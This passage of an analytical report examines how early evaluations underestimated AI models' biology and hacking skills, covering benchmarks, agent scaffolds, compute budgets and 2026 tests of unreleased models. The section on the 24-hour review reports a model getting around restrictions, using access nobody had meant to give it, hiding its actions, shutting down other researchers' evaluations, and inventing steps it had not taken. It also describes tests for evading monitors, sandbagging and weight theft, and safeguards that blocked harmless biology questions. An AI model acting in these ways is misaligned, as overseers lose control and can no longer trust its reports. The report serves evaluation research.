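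If ChatGPT agent was the first model in the High category, then o3 was not in it, even though o3 had outscored most of the virologists three months earlier. That classification is compatible with o3's score, because OpenAI was assessing overall risk and VCT covers only one kind of knowledge. Still, the three-month gap suggests that companies have a lot of discretion in deciding which evidence counts.

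### The findings of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in 2026 but did not release to the general public, scored 57.4% on VCT, compared with 48.3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic leaves out several biology tests that earlier models had saturated and puts more weight on human judgement.

More than a dozen specialists rated how much the model would help someone trying to cause a biological catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning it gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists praised the model for combining weeks' worth of reading from different fields in one session. They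 also found that it tended to propose complicated plans over simple ones that worked, and that it rarely challenged a user's mistaken assumptions.

The model did better on a design problem from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. It had to use a small set of measurements to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would work, and then propose better ones. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer. On average, it outperformed three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had tried the same problem, but not the best of them.

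Anthropic weighs such results against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached it, and applied the safeguards anyway. The higher threshold is for models that could help better-equipped teams develop weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this, mainly because of its poor scientific judgement.

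That second conclusion has become harder to defend with later models. Anthropic (2026) found in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 again met the lower threshold, and Anthropic restricted direct access to vetted users while offering the public a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that the question is now whether a model can replace expert researchers or make them much faster.

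The safeguards also affect people with harmless questions. TheZvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Claude Fable 5, the earlier public version, to hand the user over to the weaker Opus 4.8. A company that acts before it is certain will probably block some legitimate work, and this mostly affects biologists.

### Do high scores mean real help?

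Sceptics object that answering questions about a laboratory is much easier than working in one, and the results for Mythos Preview give them considerable support. The model scored more than twice the expert average on the VCT, but nobody who used it in a practical planning trial produced a complete plan.

In that trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself.

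| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet, but the best protocol still had two critical failures. The figures are noisy. Opus 4.6 appears worse than the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days instead of three.

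Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8 failures. The average matters even when every protocol fails, because small gains at each step multiply, as they did in GPT-3's arithmetic. If all 18 failures are equally likely and independent, and the average number is m, the chance of a protocol with none is

P(no critical failure) = (1 − m/18)^18

This gives about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, 0.7% for Mythos Preview and 15% at Anthropic's threshold. Real failures aren't independent, so these are not estimates of anyone's chance of success. Still, a trial with twelve participants could easily miss all but a large rise in the chance of an error-free plan.

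Even with a perfect protocol, someone still has to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic acknowledges is difficult for experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of whether models help novices with this work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. The tasks required steady hands, sterile technique and the use of specialised equipment, none of which a written test can measure. Models clearly beat experts on many written biology tests, but the evidence that they help people solve problems in the laboratory is mixed.

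The objection therefore applies most strongly to beginners and less to people who already have the practical skills, because they can spot the model's mistakes and use the rest. In Anthropic's tests, experts working with Mythos Preview consistently produced largely feasible plans, while biologists without weapons expertise did not. Even a careful trial of novices can't rule out that a model helps skilled people.

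Laboratory trials are also slow. This one tested models from mid-2025, and its results were published in February 2026, shortly before Anthropic described a more capable model. A developer that waited for laboratory results before adding safeguards would usually be acting on evidence about a model it had already replaced.

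## Why did early tests understate hacking skill?

A computer can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, so hacking tests are easier to mark than laboratory work and easy to repeat. Researchers can give the same model the same tasks with better tools, more attempts or a larger budget, and see how much the test setup affected the first score. Several teams have done this since 2024, often with very different results.

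### Meta's test and Google's tools

Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models, in April 2024. Two of the tests involved memory flaws, which are mistakes in how a program handles stored data. In the "buffer overflow" test, the model had to use such a flaw to make a small program print a score it could not normally reach. In the "advanced memory corruption" test, the model had to make a program crash. A full success earned 1.0. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence.

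Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, objected to the way Meta had set the tasks. Meta gave the model an entire source file and required a single answer, without letting it write out any reasoning or try anything first. Human experts don't work like that. Google's alternative, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, take up to 16 steps and use four tools:

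- a code browser for looking up parts of the program
- a Python environment for calculations and for preparing precise inputs
- a debugger for watching what the program did with an input
- a reporter for submitting an answer to an automatic check, or for giving up

Google ran GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that Meta had also tested, in both setups.

| Test | Meta's published score | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
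|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected tasks | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement on buffer overflows came from the tools and the room to reason. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial successes, while a single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71.

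The memory corruption result is less clear. Google reported a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the previous top score, and GPT-4 Turbo's own score in Meta's paper was 0.16. Google also added AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors more consistently. This alone doubled the single-attempt score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32, so the original setup had probably failed to register some correct answers. Naptime's tools raised the single-attempt score only to 0.36, and therest of the rise to 0.76 came from repeated attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some tasks had a much easier solution than Meta intended. Once they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55.

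Better tools didn't help every model. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Smaller models struggled to use several tools in the right order. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 0.26 with Naptime, but 0.72 after Google added an instruction to find a flaw and exploit it. As with step-by-step prompting in GPT-3, a developer who tried the tools only on a weak model could easily have concluded that they made no difference.

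Glazunov and Brand didn't think the models of 2024 were ready for real security research. They noted that every test program contained a flaw, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system. But Willison noted in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, soon found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for the developers to fix it before release. Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

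### A high-school hacking contest

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking tasks from a practice site for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the wider InterCode project, pointed out that people and models usually can't solve such a challenge in a single attempt.

Published scores rose quickly, except for a lower result in March 2024. In 2023 the InterCode team reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks. Google DeepMind's March 2024 report said Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, or about 30%. A system called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 that September. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

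These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different sets of tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on internet resources that were no longer available. If nobody could have solved those 15, EnIGMA solved 72 of the remaining 85 tasks, or 85%, and Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to about 11.

Palisade also ran several models in a setup based on the original one, so the effect of better models can be separated from the effect of better elicitation. This older-style setup allowed ten actions per attempt, showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. In the improved setup, the model wrote down its reasoning before each action, followed a plan and had up to 30 turns. It also had more tools, a full history of its work and an OpenAI feature that helped it write valid commands.

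| Setup | Model | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | GPT-4 | 40 |
| Original, one attempt | GPT-4o | 26 |
| Original, one attempt | o1-preview | 49 |
| Original, ten attempts | GPT-4o | 43 |
| Improved, five attempts | GPT-4o | 79 |
| Improved, five attempts | GPT-4o, with a plan by o1-preview | 81 |

In the original setup, the newer o1-preview solved nine more tasks than GPT-4. GPT-4o solved 36 more tasks in the improved setup than in the original, despite having half as many attempts. Most of the rise therefore came from better elicitation. The model still mattered, since replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced the best result from 81 to 71.

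Palisade also removed the improvements one at a time. Going back to the original way of reading the model's commands caused the largest loss, eight tasks. This suggests that some of the earlier failures probably came from badly formatted commands, which are weak evidence of whether a model can hack.

The agent may have memorised some answers, because the tasks had been public for some time. Turtayev and colleagues tested for this by asking it to submit answers without working on the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two and may have been easy rather than memorised. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's training data included some of the tasks, which could help explain why GPT models did better than Gemini. Memorisation explains GPT-4o's rise from 43 to 79 less well, since the same model would have memorised the same answers in both setups.

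OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported much lower scores: GPT-4o completed 19% of high-school hacking tasks, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI used different tasks and had already allowed ten attempts, hacking tools and 30 rounds of tool use, so harder tasks may account for much of the difference from Palisade's result. However, OpenAI noted that GPT-4o sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Palisade avoided this by cutting long outputs to 3,500 characters. Without this simple fix, a test partly measures how well the model manages its context window.

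InterCode-CTF is now saturated, but scaffolds still make a large difference on harder tests. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that diagnoses each failed attempt and rewrites its own prompts, tools and notes before trying again. Across four publicly accessible models and three sets of hacking tasks, it solved on average 13.6 percentage points more tasks than the unmodified agent did with 16 attempts. The largest gain was on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 practice break-ins, where Qwen3-235B's score rose from 24.3% to 63.6%.

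The unmodified agent gained only 1.4 points between its fourth and sixteenth attempts. A tester who saw that would reasonably think the model could do no better, but the agent's scaffold was limiting its score.

### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test whether it could find and exploit software flaws. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model could explain some flaws if the code was short enough, but "performed poorly at building exploits" for them. An exploit is a program or series of actions that takes advantage of a flaw. OpenAI attributed these limitations to the model's tendency to make things up and its small context window, and concluded that it was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws.

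In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues published a much higher estimate in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They collected 15 "one-day" flaws, which are public but which some users haven't yet fixed. For each one, they gave a GPT-4 agent the public description and let it use a browser, web search, a command line and tools for writing and running code. The agent took 91 lines of code. It worked on copies of the software in a closed environment, and the researchers checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

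The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts. On average, a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Each attempt cost $3.52, so a successful exploit cost about $8.80, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified five, so finding the flaw was only part of the difficulty.

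The result doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, because the researchers used a later version of GPT-4, with training data that ran to November 2023, eight months after the original release. The tools were also new, and an average attempt involved 347,000 input tokens. OpenAI's experts may have been right about the model they tested, and the study is better evidence that their conclusion had become outdated than that it was originally wrong.

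The study also drew strong criticism from the security researcher Chris Rohlf, who pointed out in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the sample was small and mostly consisted of familiar kinds of web flaw. With 15 cases, each one moves the result by almost seven percentage points. The researchers had emphasised that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. Rohlf's other main objection, reported by the technology news site The Stack, was that this meant little because the agent could search the web. He found published exploits for 11 of the 15, often as the first search result, and thought the agent was mainly combining existing material.

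Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because the paper did not include the prompts, the agent's code or its outputs. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the paper "shows no real evidence". Fang and colleagues said OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts, and they offered to share them on request. The precaution was reasonable, but readers still had to take the result largely on trust.

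Rohlf's explanation fits the drop to 7%, since an agent without a description couldn't identify which exploit to look up. Even so, attackers can also search the web, and an agent that turns a public notice into a working attack for under $10 leaves less time to install a fix. But adapting a published exploit is easier than writing one from scratch, which is the skill OpenAI's experts had tested.

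Later results on a larger sample also suggest that the 15 flaws were fairly easy. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 web flaws, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. When Fan and colleagues gave their unmodified agent the descriptions, it succeeded on 16% to 26% of single attempts, depending on the model, although all four models were newer than GPT-4. Their agent and tools were different, so the comparison is rough.

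### A hundred runs on the Linux kernel

In May 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher, was examining the network file-sharing code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Heelan had already found one flaw by hand and tested whether OpenAI's o3, released the month before, could find it too. According to Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the experiment used no scaffold or tools. The prompt described the software, named the type of flaw to look for and asked the model to avoid false alarms.

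Heelan ran o3 on about 3,300 lines of relevant code 100 times. It found the known flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and gave false reports in 28. These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But the output from the other runs contained a report of a similar flaw that was new to Heelan. It was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, who have since fixed it.

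If the runs are independent and 8% of them succeed, a tester needs about 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.92^36 ≈ 0.95). At a 1% success rate, the tester needs about 300, and a test with ten attempts has a 90% chance of producing no successes. One success in 100 is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but a test with only a few attempts would probably have missed what Heelan found.

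A real attacker would also have to tell the correct reports from the false ones. Heelan put the ratio at about one useful report to 50 useless ones. In a hacking contest an automatic check sorts them, but here the sorting took an expert, who had also chosen which code to show the model. Heelan concluded that o3 could make skilled researchers much more productive but was not about to replace them.

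The post shows how little an outsider needed to demonstrate the skill within weeks of o3's release. This isn't a proven case of late discovery, though, because the post doesn't reveal what OpenAI already knew about the model.

### Larger computing budgets

Every hacking test limits how long the model can work, often by setting a maximum number of tokens. A low limit mattered little for older models, because they soon got stuck and mostly wasted any extra time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this changed with models released from about November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

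The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Each further gain therefore costs more, but the sums are still small for a large developer. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at how ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 did on 71 such tasks. To see whether a model was still improving at the limit, they calculated

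g = (y(50M) − y(25M)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the percentage of attempts that had succeeded by a given number of tokens. The result, g, is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. All ten models scored above 1, which the researchers treated as continued improvement. This is a low bar, since a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to pass it. The models also learned whether each answer was right, which helps them know when to keep trying. That is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

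More computing doesn't improve every score. On a set of difficult medical questions, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

AISI also measures hacking skill by "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that a model completes with an 80% success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is very approximate because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. For another recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

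The newest models gained the most from a larger budget, so tests with a small budget also understate how fast models are improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimate of the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

AISI had kept the lower limit to make results comparable over time, and acknowledged in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the limit understated what models could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit in place, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it. A fixed limit is useful for comparing models, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the result without it.

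The same pattern appears in longer exercises. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, was still improving at 100 million. However, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the network has no active defenders and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

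### First and later results

| Test | First result | Later result | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer overflow test, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 1.00 | Tools, room to reason and repeated attempts |
| Meta's advanced memory corruption test, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.76 (0.55 on corrected tasks) | Better error detection, tools and repeated attempts |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | Better scaffold and repeated attempts |
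| AutoPenBench, Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 63.6% | A scaffold that the agent revised after each failure |
| Exploiting flaws, GPT-4 | "Performed poorly" | 13 of 15 known flaws | Newer version, tools, web search and different tasks |
| Finding flaws in Linux, o3 | Known flaw in 8 of 100 runs | A new flaw during another 100 runs | More code to search and many runs |
| AISI's time horizon, best models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 20 times as many tokens |

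## What did tests of unreleased models reveal in 2026?

Most of the hacking results so far come from tests of models already on sale. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found a large jump in hacking skill in a model the public could not yet use. Both companies published dates, so readers can roughly follow what they knew at each stage.

### Claude Mythos Preview, from training to limited release

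Early signs during the training of Claude Mythos Preview suggested that it would be far more capable than Anthropic's previous models. Anthropic normally let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, but it worried that this one might damage the company's own systems, so it withheld the model for a 24-hour review. The review found no reason to keep withholding the model, and staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, according to the system card.

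The company seems to have learned most of what it knows about the model's hacking skill after that date. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on 7 April, describes findings made "over the past month", which puts most of the work in March. The model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for them. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked it to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

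Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but decided against a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The company said its safety policy had not required this restriction.

Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, and point out that whatever helps a model fix flaws also helps it exploit them. Someone who looked only at the model's training goals would have missed the skill, much as they would have missed GPT-3's ability to write Python. The model's general ability was a better clue, though a vague one. In March, Anthropic was still writing that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting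 them. That was correct for Opus 4.6, but staff were already using a model for which it was probably false.

### The hacking results

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

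The 181 attacks included repeats. In the formal version of the test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes to start from, with five attempts at each, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. The model still beat earlier models after Anthropic removed those flaws. It could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's protective layers, so a successful exploit would not have been enough by itself to take over someone's computer.

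Anthropic's older tests could not have shown a jump of this size, because the model already scored at or near the maximum on nearly all of them. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking contests, it solved all 35 tasks Anthropic used in each of ten attempts. Carlini's team therefore had it look for flaws that nobody had reported, which also meant it could not have memorised the answers. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but about a thousand runs together cost nearly $20,000. As with Heelan's search of the Linux kernel, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

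The company also runs its models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and grades the worst crash they cause at each one on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, which means full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets.

In AISI's independent tests, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It didn't finish a second exercise, an attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer-network parts, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Anthropic's system card describes another outside test, in which the model found no new way to escape a properly configured and updated sandbox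 (a closed test environment).

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147 | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of open-source targets | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (the CyberGym test) | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The difference is greatest in the first two rows, where the model had to do more than show that a flaw existed.

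### What the 24-hour review missed

Anthropic designed the review to find out whether the model might act against the company from inside the company's systems. Only a small group had access to the model while specialists in security, model behaviour and model internals ran about a dozen quick tests in parallel. They had another AI model try to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations, then repeated this after suppressing the internal signals that appear when the model suspects a test. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. They measured how well the model could complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, and checked whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills. Security experts also tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

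The model refused to steal either, even under pressure, and the team found no sign of consistent harmful goals. The team did find that the model was better than its predecessor at hidden tasks and sometimes invented steps it hadn't carried out. None of the tests Anthropic describes measured how well the model could find flaws or write exploits. The review mainly tested propensity, so it could hardly have revealed the results in the table above.

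It also missed the most worrying behaviour, which is a more serious criticism because the team was looking for it. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Early versions of the model occasionally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. They got around restrictions, used access nobody had meant to give them and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. When one researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, it also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means rather than pursuing a hidden goal. The company acknowledged that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first gave staff the model.

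Anthropic gave several reasons in a later retrospective. The worst behaviour appeared in long sessions on computers connected to a network, and the automated tester had trouble simulating sessions of that length. Only a small group had access, so people used the model for far fewer kinds of work than they would once the whole company had it. With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on blatant failures. The incidents were also rare, so a short test was unlikely to contain one.

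As with Heelan's runs of o3, the rarer a behaviour is, the more responses a tester needs to see it, but here the numbers are much larger. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt to get around restrictions, a tester would need at least 30,000 responses. For clear dishonesty, the tester would need at least 1.5 million. These estimates apply only if the test resembles real work. If it leaves out the long sessions in which the behaviour occurs, extra responses won't help much.

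Mythos Preview had sometimes cheated in loosely similar ways during training, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether it would do the same in real use. In tests of how likely a model was to misbehave, every version that staff used looked less risky than Opus 4.6. The danger had still grown, because a more skilful model can do more damage when it misbehaves and because staff trusted this one with more access and less supervision. Anthropic compares this to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs.

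The company changed the training in response, and says that nearly all the incidents, including the worst, involved earlier versions. It plans to repeat the review for future models, rehearse it on an earlier checkpoint, and run more tests inside the software that staff use. These changes should help with the long sessions, but less with rare events.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process, and that these had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. It doesn't name the oversights there, but two errors it reports elsewhere in the card would fit that description.

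One error was a software bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context during the tests of AI research skills, even if they could handle a million. A model with too little context can lose track of a long task, and a similar problem may have held back GPT-4o in OpenAI's hacking tests. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and found that the corrections didn't change its earlier conclusions. The other error was in Cybench, which had marked some correct answers wrong. This matters little for a model that scores 100%, but it would have made earlier models look weaker than they were.

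The same passage mentions a second risk, that Anthropic had relied too heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to learn what it was doing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a likely cause. In about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training, a technical error gave the program that scored the model access to the model's private reasoning. This may have taught the model to write reasoning that scored well instead of reasoning that reflected how it reached its answer. Anthropic doesn't know how much effect this had. The error also affected Opus 4.6.

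Anthropic judged that none of these mistakes created a serious danger at the model's current level, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". This admission is unusually frank for a company's report on its own product. It also means some scores in earlier system cards were probably too low, and readers had no way of knowing.

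### How large was the jump?

Anthropic's announcement attracted plenty of scepticism. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is also a way to advertise it, and outsiders couldn't check most of the claims because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed in April. Some critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests, and that releasing that model had not led to a catastrophe.

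Anthropic replied with results from harder tests. No public test of exploit-writing was difficult enough when the company announced Mythos Preview, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), but university researchers released two new ones within weeks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine on 21 of them. No other model did so with the standard tools, and only one did so with a private scaffold, on two flaws. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

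These results have limitations. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both tests, although the ExploitBench researchers checked the results and transcripts. ExploitGym's main setup also turns off some standard security protections. Still, marketing is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between two Claude models tested under the same conditions.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful outside assessment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These ranges overlap, so the index alone doesn't show how far apart the two models are. Epoch AI also found good reasons why the models had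 looked so similar at first. Several early comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, and some used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The April version later succeeded in three of ten attempts at the industrial exercise that Mythos Preview had failed in AISI's first report.

The case is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after the partners got access. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw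 is probably easier than locating it in a large program, though, so this doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws themselves.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, so it may have had few flaws left to find. Because that makes it a hard test of whether the model can find what other tools miss, the result is a poor guide to how the model would do on ordinary software.

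Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Carlini's team had some evidence for the second point. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Heelan's experience with o3's false reports suggests that this saves experts a great deal of time.

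Anthropic's evidence is mostly about exploiting flaws, so it doesn't fully resolve the doubts about Mythos Preview's ability to find them. The exception is a test on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Models had to find the flaw in each contract and then exploit it, and Mythos Preview was the only Claude model to succeed on all 12. But success on 12 small programs doesn't show how well it would find flaws in a browser or an operating system.

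Many attacks don't depend on finding new flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much of the harm from hacking comes from flaws that are already public but that many users haven't yet fixed, and that the fix itself helps attackers locate the flaw. These attackers need help exploiting the flaw, not finding it, so Mythos Preview could be dangerous even if it were no better than older models at finding new flaws.

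### OpenAI's delay of Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on Astra, an unreleased model. The company could no longer rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking skill, the level above "High" in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had run the tests "over the past few days" and reached this conclusion the night before. MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) reports that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High.

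According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, OpenAI considers a model critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many important, well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

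OpenAI acted before it had proof, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 and biology, but it got proof, or something close to it, within the month. During further testing, Astra found two zero-days and combined them into a single attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI began reporting both to the people who maintain the software. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. That possibility makes the score weak evidence, so OpenAI built its own version of the test, which it labelled June–August 2026.

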